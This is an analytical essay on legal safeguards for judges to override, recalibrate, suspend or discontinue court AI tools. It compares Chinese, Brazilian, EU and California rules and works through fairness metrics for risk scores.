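# Safeguards that let judges override, recalibrate or suspend AI tools used in court

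## The proposal and the court tools it concerns

A court AI tool is software that gives a judge a score, a recommendation, a set of similar cases or a draft text for a decision the judge must make. Courts in the United States use such tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Chinese courts use them to suggest criminal sentences, find earlier judgments on similar facts and draft parts of new ones. Brazilian courts have built their own drafting assistants. Official policy in all three countries leaves the decision to the judge.

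In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, an article forthcoming in the University of Toronto Law Journal, Lim and Akdemir (2026), two legal scholars at the National University of Singapore, argue that Chinese courts should let judges change an AI tool, or switch it off for a time, when it leads to unequal treatment. This is a stronger power than declining to follow a tool in a single case, which leaves it producing the same kind of output for other defendants and judges.

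### The wording of the proposal

The article mainly compares how Chinese courts and common law courts (those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia) use words such as "bias" and "transparency" for different things. Near the end, Lim and Akdemir try out what they call reciprocal translation, in which each legal system restates the other's concern in its own terms and borrows what fits. Common law courts treat a biased tool mainly as a violation of individual rights, while Chinese policy treats it largely as a threat to social harmony. Lim and Akdemir see an overlap, because both systems object to unequal treatment that nobody can justify. They therefore recommend, in a single sentence, that Chinese courts adopt explicit safeguards "allowing judges to recalibrate or suspend AI tools". The safeguards would apply when the tools "reveal patterns of unreasonable differential treatment"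 or when following the tools' recommendations "would result in unequal treatment disturbing social order".

Each situation is a trigger, a stated condition under which a court may or must use a power to recalibrate or suspend an AI tool. We call them the pattern trigger and the social-order trigger.

The pattern trigger concerns output that the tool has already produced. Unreasonable differential treatment, a phrase from China's Personal Information Protection Law, means treating people or groups differently without a legally acceptable reason. One strange recommendation cannot satisfy this trigger. Someone has to collect and compare recommendations from many cases, and an individual judge is badly placed to do that because she sees only her own docket.

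The social-order trigger applies if judges following the tool would be likely to cause public disorder because the tool treats people unequally. No harm need have occurred yet. For example, it would apply if a tool recommended a much lighter sentence for a popular local official than for a clerk who had taken a bribe of the same size, and public unrest was the likely result. It would not apply if the tool recommended the same lawful sentence for the official as for anyone else who took a bribe of that size, even if a crowd gathered outside the court to protest.

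The word "unreasonable" appears only in the pattern trigger. Read literally, the social-order trigger would also cover a difference that has a good legal reason, such as a shorter sentence for a defendant who confessed, if the public resented it enough. Lim and Akdemir probably do not intend this, since they refer in the preceding sentence to differential treatment that lacks a reasonable basis. A court that copied the wording into a rule would do well to add "unreasonable" to the social-order trigger.

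The proposal leaves most other details open. "Judges" could mean the judge hearing the case, a panel, a court president or the Supreme People's Court, which is China's highest court. The article gives no measure for "patterns", no minimum number of cases and no comparison group. It also doesn't specify how long a suspension may last, what ends it, or who could review a decision to suspend or a refusal to do so. "Allowing" suggests that judges may act but need not, though this is an inference from one word. The article later describes more concrete mechanisms, such as annexes in which each country would state what it means by "bias", but these concern international AI agreements. These gaps are not much of a criticism of an article about comparative vocabulary, but they leave nearly all of the design work to others.

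Introducing the safeguard may take more work in China than elsewhere. Lim and Akdemir themselves say that challenging the curated data behind court tools is outside the role of both judges and litigants, so the safeguard would give judges a kind of authority over the tools that they do not now have. Many judges would be unprepared for it, because training in the AI used in Chinese criminal justice is neither mandatory nor systematic, according to the AI Justice Atlas of the University of Oxford.

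### Four kinds of tool

Whether a judge could ever notice that a trigger applies depends on what the tool puts in front of her.

The best-known risk score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which courts in a number of US states consult for bail, sentencing and parole. The program applies a fixed formula to facts about a defendant, such as age, earlier convictions and employment, and returns a number for the risk of reoffending. The judge sees the number but not how the formula weighs each fact, because the developer treats that as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this secrecy in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. Still, a number suits the pattern trigger well, since anyone with enough scores can compare them across groups without knowing the formula. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a survey of court AI in Brazil, China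 and the United States, describes risk assessment as the one area where American courts have adopted algorithms at a relatively high rate. For other purposes these courts are mostly still experimenting, and more than 50 are testing AI for legal research, document review and case management.

China's Uniform Sentencing Assistance System analyses the circumstances of an offence and recommends sentencing parameters within the limits of the law, to reduce differences between courts. Unlike a risk score, which describes the defendant and leaves the consequence to the judge, its output suggests a punishment. Lim and Akdemir remark that such a sentence can be correct by the system's rules and still unsuitable for the particular person.

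According to a 2023 report on the digitisation of Chinese courts, cited by Sprick (2026) in *AI for China's Courts*, 91% of them use smart sentencing tools. The figure doesn't measure how often judges follow the tools' recommendations, which Lim and Akdemir say researchers have barely examined. They raise the possibility that judges might bring their drafts superficially into line with the system and exercise their discretion by other means. If so, the pattern of a tool's recommendations could be worse than the pattern of actual sentences, or better.

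The main example of similar-case retrieval is Faxin 2.0, a platform backed by the Supreme People's Court that went live in 2020. It works inside the electronic system where judges handle their files. The judge sees earlier decisions on similar facts, the applicable law, and the range of earlier outcomes, such as sentences in a criminal case or damages in a civil one. If her draft falls outside that range, she may also get an automatic alert. The parties see only the final judgment.

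Ferrari and colleagues describe a wider family of Chinese systems, called Same Type Case Reference, that do more than retrieve cases. A judge can upload a complaint or the record of a hearing, and the software looks for comparable cases. It can also suggest an outcome, calculate an expected sentence and draft a judgment. Over 97% of Chinese courts have automatic case-pushing, according to the 2023 report that Sprick cites. The pattern trigger is hard to apply to these tools because the distortion may lie in cases the judge never sees. China Judgments Online, the public database that feeds many of these systems, leaves out judgments that the authorities consider controversial, and a judge who looks at ten similar cases cannot tell from the list which ones are missing.

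The drafting tools run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In Rio de Janeiro, judges can ask a system called ASSIS to draft a decision from the case file and existing case law. The most extensive example is in Shenzhen, where the courts launched an AI-assisted trial system in June 2024. According to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, the system gives judges an analysis of the facts and key issues, along with relevant precedents. During the hearing it keeps a running record of what each side says and flags ambiguities, and afterwards it drafts the judgment. In one loan dispute, it picked out inconsistencies in the loan agreements and interest rates, and the judge asked the parties about them.

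The order of these steps matters for any safeguard. In Liu and Li (2024), *How do judges use large language models?*, a case study of the Shenzhen system, the judge first makes a decision, the model then writes reasons for it, and the judge revises the text. Liu and Li suspect that this strengthens whatever the judge already believed, although their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence. If this order is right, unequal outcomes in Shenzhen may come from the judges, in which case changing the model would not remove them. The order may not always hold. In November 2025 the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported on a judge in a property tribunal who produced more than 70% of a draft judgment with a single click after the hearing. She called "the reasoning and outcome" highly satisfactory, which suggests that the draft included the outcome.

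Shenzhen's AI system now covers 85 court procedures, from filing a case to preparing documents, according to *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026). The same article reports that the city's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. These figures come from the court itself, and cases per judge can also rise because more cases are filed or there are fewer judges. *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (AsiaNews, 2026) reports that 23 courts in 11 provinces already use the system, and the Shenzhen court says that dozens more cities will follow.

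Officially, all of this is assistance, as Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, repeated in his March 2026 report to the national legislature (Caixin Global, 2026). The people closest to the Shenzhen system are more concerned than that might suggest. The system now uses several AI agents working together (agents are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves), according to the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*. The full text of the guidelines, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, which Meng and Liu (2026) drafted for a group that included the Shenzhen court, warns that agents could hollow out core judicial powers.

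### Four powers over a tool

Lim and Akdemir name two powers, recalibration and suspension, which are easy to confuse with two related powers, override and discontinuation. The four differ most in how they affect judges who had no part in the decision.

| Power | What it changes | How long it lasts | Effect on other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The decision in one case, where the judge does not follow the tool | As long as that decision stands | None: they get the same output as before |
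| Recalibration | The tool's scores, cut-offs, inputs, instructions or version | Until someone changes the tool again | Different output in their future cases |
| Suspension | Whether the tool runs, for one type of case, one court or a whole court system | Temporarily | No output for the time being |
| Discontinuation | Whether the tool remains available at all | Permanently | No output from this tool again |

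A hypothetical bail case shows how one safeguard leads to the next. A court's tool scores defendants from 1 to 10 and recommends detention from 7 upward. A young tenant arrested for shoplifting scores 7, mostly because his record shows two missed hearings. His lawyer proves that the court posted both summonses to a flat he had already left, so the judge overrides the recommendation and releases him. A week later, another tenant with the same history also scores 7. A different judge hears his case, does not ask about the summonses, and sends him to jail.

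Court staff then review a year of scores. They find that tenants collect "missed" hearings in this way far more often than homeowners because they move more often. There is no legal reason to score them higher for it, so the court has the supplier stop counting hearings for which the summons never arrived. After this recalibration, the young man's history would produce a 5. Every judge in the court now gets lower scores for such defendants, including any judge who thought the old scores were fine. But the change applies only to future scores, so the man stays in jail until somebody reopens his case.

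The court may not be able to make the correction yet, because its records do not show which letters arrived. It can then suspend the tool for bail hearings while clerks reconstruct the postal data, and keep using it for parole. During those weeks, no judge receives bail scores, regardless of how much they relied on them before. Judges instead follow a fallback procedure, which is the court's way of handling cases while a tool is out of use.

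If the clerks find that the data can't be repaired, and that the score predicts very little without the missed hearings, the court may discontinue the tool, which means withdrawing it permanently. A suspended tool can return when the problem is fixed, but after a discontinuation the court would have to adopt a bail score again.

Real systems blur the line between override and recalibration. In its tender for the second phase of the city's "digital court", *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, the Shanghai High People's Court asks for software that automatically extracts the relevant elements of a case and lets the judge edit and save them. A judge who corrects a wrong element changes the tool's output only in her own case, so her correction is an override. Rewriting the software's extraction rule would be recalibration. So would a new version of a language model that changes the drafts judges receive,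 even if the supplier installed it as a routine update that no judge had requested.

Elsewhere in their article, Lim and Akdemir propose something like an override. They suggest narrow exceptions for unusual facts, which would let Chinese judges depart from a range the AI has set if they give brief reasons that supervisors can review. Read literally, the social-order trigger could apply to a single notorious case, if following the tool would treat one defendant unequally and lead to street protests. An override would already deal with that case without affecting other judges' work. Suspension fits better where the tool would repeat the same recommendation in many cases before anyone could correct it.

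## What existing rules already allow

China, Brazil and the European Union already have written rules on the AI tools their judges use, although most of the EU rules do not apply yet. All three protect a judge's power to override a tool, but they are much less clear about recalibrating or suspending one.

Suppose a court uses software that suggests how much compensation an injured worker should get, and a judge notices that it keeps proposing less for women than for men with the same injury and wage. She can award the right sum in her own case, but it is less clear who may correct the software or switch it off for her colleagues, how quickly they must do so, and whether the women who have already received too little will be told.

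### China's 2022 Opinions

*The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a policy document from China's Supreme People's Court, took effect on 8 December 2022 and covers courts nationwide. Five of its twenty points set out principles, and most of the others encourage courts to build more AI.

Principle 5 lets judges override AI output. AI may not decide in place of the judge, however far the technology advances, and its output serves only as a reference. Every user also has the right to decide whether to use AI assistance and to stop interacting with a tool. The judge in the example can therefore ignore the proposed sum, or close the program and work out the compensation herself. However, these rights cover only her own use of the tool.

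The rights belong to "users", so there is some doubt about whether a judge holds them even at her own desk. Under principle 5, AI output may serve as a reference for supervising and managing judges as well as for deciding cases. Point 10 encourages courts to develop software that issues deviation alerts, which are automatic warnings that a judge's draft departs from the usual standards. If court managers receive the alerts, they are arguably the users, and the tool could still flag the draft of a judge who declines to consult it. The Opinions do not settle this point. A rule based on principle 5 should give the right to the judge whose work the tool affects, whoever operates it.

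Both triggers that Lim and Akdemir propose have some basis in this document. Principle 4 requires AI products to be free from discrimination and prejudice, and adds that flaws in a model or its data must not impair the fairness of a trial. This is close to the pattern trigger but sets no threshold. Principle 7 forbids uses of AI that damage "public interests and social order", which is close to the social-order trigger.

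Principle 7 also calls for a mechanism for managing risks, responding to emergencies and investigating who is responsible. It does not mention suspending a tool, though that would be an obvious emergency response, and it does not specify who must set up the mechanism or who may use it.

The Supreme People's Court is the body most likely to have the power to suspend an AI tool. Under point 13, it sets technical standards for the courts' AI and guides and regulates what lower courts build, so it could probably order a lower court to take a tool offline. This is an inference from the Court's general supervisory role, since the power is not stated. A local court can presumably also stop running its own software. Point 20 mentions a Judicial AI Ethics Council, through which courts are to carry out ethical reviews, compliance reviews and security assessments. The reviews' stated purpose is to reduce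 cybersecurity risks, which have little to do with unequal compensation, and the power to review a tool does not by itself include the power to stop it. None of these routes starts with an individual judge.

The court's statements in 2026 have not filled the gap. In his March work report, the court's president, Zhang Jun, called for steady and prudent development of AI-assisted trial systems and affirmed that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, Caixin reported. Judges therefore answer for decisions shaped partly by tools that somebody else controls. They are free to ignore a tool, which helps when they can see an error in the file but does little about a pattern that appears only across hundreds of cases. The court issued further Opinions on AI in September 2026, but these cover disputes about AI that come before the courts, not the courts' own tools.

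### Brazil's Resolution 615/2025

Brazil's written rules go furthest. In March 2025, the National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the country's courts, adopted new rules to replace a 2020 text that predated generative AI. Its *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025) gave courts twelve months from publication to make existing tools comply, and that period has ended.

Under Article 10, courts may not use software "in the justification of judicial decisions" if it assesses people's traits or behaviour to predict crimes or reoffending. This ban would cover a score like COMPAS if a judge relied on it in her reasons. Read narrowly, it would not cover a score that stays out of the reasons, for example one that only helps prison staff decide how closely to supervise somebody. The article also bans emotion recognition from biometric patterns and software that ranks people by behaviour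 or social status to judge whether their claims or testimony are plausible. Tools whose results the user cannot review or change are also unlawful, so a court may have a tool only if its user can override it. If a tool comes to fall into one of these categories while in use, it must be discontinued.

For every other tool, the main provision is article 8, which applies when someone identifies a discriminatory bias or a conflict with the Resolution's principles. The remedies are temporary suspension (immediate or scheduled), correction, and permanent elimination of the tool or its bias. If the bias cannot be removed, the tool must be discontinued and its registration in Sinapses, the judiciary's national platform for AI models, is cancelled. A report must explain the measures and the reasons for them. These remedies correspond to suspension, recalibration and discontinuation, so article 8 is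 the nearest existing model for what Lim and Akdemir propose. It covers low-risk tools as well as high-risk ones and sets no minimum number of affected cases.

Article 17 also requires action when a tool proves hard to explain or examine, whether or not anyone has found bias. The people responsible must promptly correct the problem, or discontinue the tool if they cannot. A court that could not find out how its compensation software weighs a claimant's history would have to act even if no one had yet compared the sums for men and women.

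Under article 8, corrective measures "shall be adopted", but the article does not specify who must adopt them. Other articles suggest that this is the responsibility of the court that built or bought the tool. Article 5 requires courts to monitor their tools and adjust them when they find a conflict with fundamental rights. Article 12 requires them to appoint people or internal committees to oversee the systems, analyse reports and recommend improvements. Article 37 requires them to end a project if a reasoned decision finds that it breaks the rules and cannot be fixed. The sensible reading is that the court decides as an institution, probably through its president or an internal committee. But if the court does nothing, it is hard to say which official has failed to do their job. The Resolution also does not give the judge who noticed the compensation gap any right to demand a suspension.

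A judge has strong protection in her own case. Article 32 entitles her to see the assumptions and methods behind a result and frees her from any obligation to follow it, and article 34 lets her modify any output. Article 21 requires the court's case system to show on its main screen which AI models and versions it uses, so a judge whose drafts suddenly look different can check whether the model has changed.

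Article 15 creates the Judiciary National Artificial Intelligence Committee, which sits above the individual courts. Of its fourteen full members, only the judges, court staff and representatives of the judicial training schools can vote. Members from the bar, the public prosecutor's office, the public defender's office and civil society may speak but not vote. There is a case for denying prosecutors a vote, since they are a party in criminal trials and would be voting on software used in judging their own cases. But the same rule denies a vote to public defenders and civil society, who are more likely than a judge to hear from the people a biased tool has harmed. If there are signs that a tool violates fundamental rights, the bar, the prosecutor's office and other legitimate entities may see its impact assessments and petition the committee to consider an audit.

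It is doubtful whether the committee can suspend a court's own tool. Under articles 9 and 16, it can order audits, move a tool into a higher risk class and require an impact assessment. When it finds a breach, it sets a deadline for correction under article 41, based on how serious the breach is. Article 40 describes its monitoring as non-disciplinary and allows it to report breaches to "the competent authority", without naming one. The National Council of Justice gave the committee more power over commercial chatbots and similar products that judges use under private licences. The committee can limit or prohibit these if they break conditions such as those on training, data protection and confidentiality, or if there is a well-founded risk that they will. It can also reconsider a ban when the product's terms change, whereas article 8 has no comparable provision for a suspended court tool.

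In an urgent case the committee's president can act alone, subject to the full committee's approval, and the Council's plenary can confirm or change the committee's decisions. This is a workable model for fast action with later review, but it would be more useful if the committee clearly had the power to suspend an AI tool.

Article 42 sets the Resolution's only fixed deadline for reacting to a problem. Courts must report adverse events to the committee within 72 hours of identifying them, along with the causes and the corrective measures taken. An adverse event is an incident that harms system operations, data security or service delivery. This includes crashes and data leaks, but might not include software that runs without faults and proposes less money for women. A careful court would report unequal compensation as bad service delivery, but another court could reasonably read the definition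 as excluding it. Adding discriminatory output to the definition would close this gap. The drafters should then also let courts explain the causes after the initial report, because few courts could explain a statistical pattern in three days.

Suspensions are better publicized than in China. Under article 25, the Council publishes a list of the judiciary's AI applications on its website, and the list must show any suspension or discontinuation. The Council may remove a suspended tool from the catalogue, but it must announce and justify the removal. The website list is the first place to look for tools that courts have suspended under the Resolution. It may miss short suspensions, since the Council only has to revise it every twelve months or when an application changes significantly.

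Article 19 requires the court's internal system to log the use of generative AI in drafting a decision, but lets the judge choose whether to mention it in the decision itself. A woman who was awarded too little might therefore never know that software helped to draft the decision, though the court could at least use the log to find her case later.

How closely a court must monitor a tool depends on the tool's risk class. Software that reaches conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts, including the amount of damages, is high-risk. The court must audit it regularly and publish the findings of an impact assessment. Software that produces supporting text for a judgment is low-risk as long as the judge supervises and finalises the document. Software that detects departures from earlier decision patterns is also low-risk if it only supports the court internally and does not replace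 human evaluation. Courts need only monitor and review low-risk tools periodically. Rio de Janeiro's drafting assistant ASSIS could therefore receive lighter checks than a compensation calculator, even though a draft judgment may also contain a sum of money.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI as a product, including in courts. It divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The deployer of a court tool will usually be the court or the ministry that runs its computers. A judge works for the deployer, and what the Act lets her do depends on that position.

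Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including, in point 8, AI intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and the law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. *Recital 61*, reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the reason as potential "biases, errors and opacity". The European Commission's examples include systems that analyse a case, identify the applicable law and draft all or part of the judgment. A drafting system like Shenzhen's would therefore be high-risk in the EU, while Brazil puts much drafting support in its lower risk class.

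The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *High risk AI systems* that a system listed as high-risk may fall outside that class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not significantly affect the outcome of decisions. It must also meet one of the conditions in article 6(3). One of these covers software that detects departures from earlier decision patterns and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A supplier of deviation alerts might try to rely on this condition, but the argument looks weak when the alert reaches the judge before she signs, because her assessment is not yet complete and the alert is meant to influence it.

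Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The stop button may not let a court suspend a tool for all its judges. In a court with forty judges, a provider could probably satisfy the article with a button that ends one judge's session but leaves the service running for the others.

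Article 26(5) creates a duty to suspend. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the duty applies when a deployer has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may create a risk in the sense of article 79, which includes risks to fundamental rights. The deployer must then inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay, and "shall suspend the use of that system". In the example, the judge could show the court's management a set of matched cases in which women were offered less. Since equal treatment of women and men is a fundamental right in the EU, the court would find it hard to deny that it had reason to act. It would not need to prove the bias first, because the duty applies even if the system only "may" create a risk.

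This duty is stronger than anything in the Chinese or Brazilian texts because it specifies who must act and leaves no choice. But it covers risks that arise when the court follows the instructions. If judges use the compensation software for a kind of injury it was never built for, the court has broken a separate duty to follow the instructions, and the suspension clause does not clearly apply. The article also doesn't limit how long a suspension can last, set a test for ending it or require a public announcement. People must be told that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, which is more than Brazilian litigants can count on, but the article gives them no right to be told later that the system was biased.

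The EU AI Act allows courts to give judges the power to halt an AI tool, but does not require it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and are free to organise this as they like. A court could therefore appoint one or two of its judges as overseers and authorise them to halt the tool for everyone.

Recalibration falls mainly to the provider. Article 20 requires a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform the deployers. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority, normally within fifteen days of becoming aware of them. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory output can qualify. Brazil's 72-hour deadline is much shorter, but this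 kind of harm may never trigger it.

In each country, a public body called the market surveillance authority enforces the Act. If it finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it can order correction, withdrawal or recall under article 79, within fifteen working days at most. For justice tools, the European Commission's *Article 74* gives this role to the data protection authority or another body appointed under the same conditions. The article adds that supervision must "in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities" or interfere with their judicial work. The power to enforce the Act and the duty not to interfere can conflict. An order to switch off the compensation software changes how every judge in the court works, although it doesn't tell any of them what to award. The authority can probably act against the tool as long as it leaves the judgments alone. But the best evidence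 of bias may be in those judgments, and it is unclear how far the authority may examine them.

Most of this does not bind courts yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the core rules for Annex III systems, including articles 14, 20 and 26, to 2 December 2027. Articles 73, 74 and 79 belong to a chapter that has applied since 2 August 2026, but until the core rules apply, an authority has few obligations to enforce against a court tool. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

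Tools already in use have even longer to comply. Under the amended article 111, a system in service before December 2027 comes under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include courts, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. According to the recitals, the exemption covers a type and model rather than individual copies. A tool that a single court adopts in November 2027 could therefore spread unchanged to every court in the country, and until August 2030 none of them would have a duty under article 26(5) to suspend it. Because a significant redesign ends the exemption early, a provider asked to remove a biased input also has a reason to insist that a small adjustment is enough.

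Other changes by the European Union are more helpful to anyone checking for bias. The new article 4a lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would be adequate. The court must keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. Article 4a does not require deployers to look for bias. Under the amended article 77, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a tool's documentation through the market surveillance authority. National authorities also continue to supervise justice tools, because the amendments exclude these tools from the exclusive powers of the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI.

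### UNESCO and California

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for AI in courts in December 2025. They set out fifteen principles for judicial institutions and individual judges, including auditability and human oversight. A court can borrow from them when it writes its own rules, but because they are only guidance, they cannot give a judge a power that national law withholds.

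California's Rule 10.430 is binding but narrow. Since September 2025 it has required every state court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must forbid unlawful discrimination through AI and require users to take reasonable steps to correct errors and remove biased content. The rule covers all work by court staff, but it covers judges only in tasks outside their role of deciding cases. A separate advisory standard applies when a judge decides a case, so the compensation example would fall outside the rule. A risk score like COMPAS would also fall outside it, because it does not generate text. The rule implies that a court may prohibit generative AI altogether, and a court that did so after a bad experience would in effect discontinue its generative AI tools.

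### Who may act, and when

None of these texts gives an individual judge power over the tools her colleagues use. An EU court would come closest if it chose to appoint a judge as overseer with authority to halt the system. A drafter could take the remedies from Brazil's article 8, the named actor and the duty to suspend from the EU's article 26(5), and the public list from Brazil's article 25, but would have to write new conditions for ending a suspension.

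| Rule | Who may act | Trigger | How fast | How publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, principle 5 | Any user, for their own use | None needed | At once | No notice required |
| China, principle 7 | Nobody named | Harm to public order, public interests or social order | No deadline | No notice required |
| Brazil, articles 32 and 34 | The judge, in her own case | None needed | At once | No notice required |
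| Brazil, article 8 | Nobody named, probably the court that runs the tool | Discriminatory bias or conflict with the Resolution's principles | Suspension may be immediate, but there is no deadline | Suspensions appear on the Council's public list |
| Brazil, articles 41 and 42 | The court reports adverse events; the national committee sets deadlines for correcting breaches | Adverse event, or breach of the rules | Report within 72 hours; correction by the committee's deadline | Report goes to the committee |
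| EU, article 14 (from December 2027) | The person overseeing the tool | None needed for an override | At once | No notice required |
| EU, article 26(5) (from December 2027) | The deployer, usually the court or ministry, which must suspend | Reason to consider that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Notice without undue delay | Notice to the provider or distributor and the authority |
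| EU, articles 20 and 73 | The provider, which must correct and report | Breach of the Act, or a serious incident | Correction immediately; report normally within 15 days | Notice to deployers and the authority |
| EU, article 79 | The market surveillance authority | Risky system that breaks the Act | Correction within 15 working days at most | Notice to other authorities if the problem crosses borders |
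| California, Rule 10.430 | Each court, through its policy | Left to the court | Left to the court | Left to the court |

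## Defining unreasonable differential treatment so that it can be measured

To use the pattern trigger, a court has to know which people to compare, what to count and how big a difference matters. The statute that the phrase "unreasonable differential treatment" comes from is little help with this, because its drafters had shops in mind.

### A phrase from consumer law

The phrase "unreasonable differential treatment" comes from article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), in force since November 2021. Under the article, anyone who uses personal data in automated decisions must ensure that the results are fair and impartial, whatever the decision is about. The article also forbids unreasonable differential treatment, but only in prices and other terms of a transaction. According to Xinhua's *Draft law proposes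 banning big data-enabled price discrimination* (2021), the target was price discrimination against existing customers. Wen and Zhu (2025), in *从消费者权到个人信息保护*, call the provision the central rule against this practice and add that consumers very rarely win such claims. Chinese courts have probably had few chances to explain what makes a difference unreasonable, even for prices.

Lim and Akdemir apply the phrase to adjudication without justifying this, and it may not fit. Customers who book the same hotel room for the same night are easy to compare, but no two burglaries are quite the same, and a large part of a judge's job is treating burglars differently. It is also doubtful whether a court AI tool makes "automated decisions" at all, since Chinese policy leaves the decision to the judge.

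Borrowing the phrase is still defensible. The rule on fair and impartial results is not limited to commerce, and the law covers public bodies in a separate section on state organs. Criminal law, unlike retail, also lists reasons that may change the outcome, such as a confession or an earlier conviction. If none of them explains a difference between two sentences, a court can call it unreasonable with more confidence than it could for two hotel prices. A drafter can keep the phrase but should define it in the rule itself. Principle 4 of the 2022 Opinions, which requires court AI to be free from discrimination, is a safer legal basis than article 24.

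Lim and Akdemir also write that Chinese law assesses "unreasonable" partly by the impact on social order. Article 24 does not mention social order, and adding it would make measurement impossible, because the same sentencing gap would be reasonable in a calm province but unreasonable during unrest. Public reaction should be considered under the social-order trigger instead.

### Discrimination and plain inconsistency

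Suppose a sentencing tool adds two months whenever the file describes the defendant as a migrant. This is direct discrimination, because the tool treats people differently based on their group. Another tool adds two months for anyone without a fixed address. This rule applies to everybody but affects migrants far more often, so it may be indirect discrimination. Mazaraki and Honcharuk (2025) use the American terms disparate treatment and disparate impact in *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*. They write that even without any intention to discriminate, the legal test is whether the difference is relevant and proportionate.

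Removing group membership from a tool's inputs addresses only direct discrimination. In its review of the research, *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) notes that risk assessment tools do not use race but typically use age, and that Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white ones. Removal can even cause discrimination, because a tool that scores women as if they were men may overestimate how many of them will reoffend.

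A tool can also be erratic without favouring any group. If a court enters the same file twice and gets 12 months the first time and 18 the second, nobody has suffered discrimination, but a defendant given the higher figure has a fair complaint. Lim and Akdemir suggest that common law courts could treat arbitrary variation between comparable cases as indirect discrimination or as arbitrary decision-making. Arbitrary decision-making fits better, because indirect discrimination requires a disadvantaged group. No legally acceptable reason explains the extra six months, so they count as unreasonable differential treatment. A trigger clause should cover this case separately and require a test that runs the same file several times.

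### Error rates in a worked example

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the performance of a tool that predicts an event, such as a new offence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that if fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that never flags anyone is right more than 95% of the time. More useful measures count each kind of error separately.

Take two groups of 1,000 people, and suppose for now that the court knows what each of them went on to do.

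| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffend | 270 | 120 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 180 | 80 |
| Not flagged, but reoffend | 130 | 80 |
| Not flagged, and do not reoffend | 420 | 720 |
| Base rate | 40% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 32.5% | 40% |

The base rate is the share of the group that reoffends, which is 400 out of 1,000 people in group A and 200 out of 1,000 in group B. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, which is 270 out of 450 in group A and 120 out of 200 in group B. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders that the tool flags, which is 180 out of 600 in group A and 80 out of 800 in group B. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders that the tool misses.

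A judge who follows up the flagged defendants sees nothing wrong, since six in ten reoffend in either group. But among people who would not have reoffended, the tool flags three in ten in group A and only one in ten in group B.

Calibration, another common measure, compares predicted probabilities with outcomes. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the people it scores at a 10% risk will reoffend, and a court can check this separately for each group. Very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. It would also be a weak trigger by itself. If 40% of group A and 20% of group B reoffend, a tool that gave everyone their group's rate as a risk score would be perfectly calibrated for both groups, but a cut-off of 30% would flag all of group A and nobody in group B.

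### Why unequal base rates force a choice

The gap in the false positive rates is not an accident of these numbers. Write p for the base rate and N for the size of the group. Then pN people reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. The PPV determines how many wrong flags come with the correct ones. At a PPV of 60% there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones, or in general (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags per correct flag. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

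FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 2/3 × 2/3 × 0.675, or 30%. For group B it is 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 10%.

If a court demands the same PPV and the same FNR for both groups, the last two factors are equal and the false positive rates are proportional to p/(1 − p). That ratio is 2/3 for group A and 1/4 for group B, so group A's false positive rate has to be about 2.7 times as high as group B's. With an FNR of 40% in both groups, group A's rate would be 26.7%. Its rate in the example is 3.3 points higher because the tool catches a larger share of group A's reoffenders.

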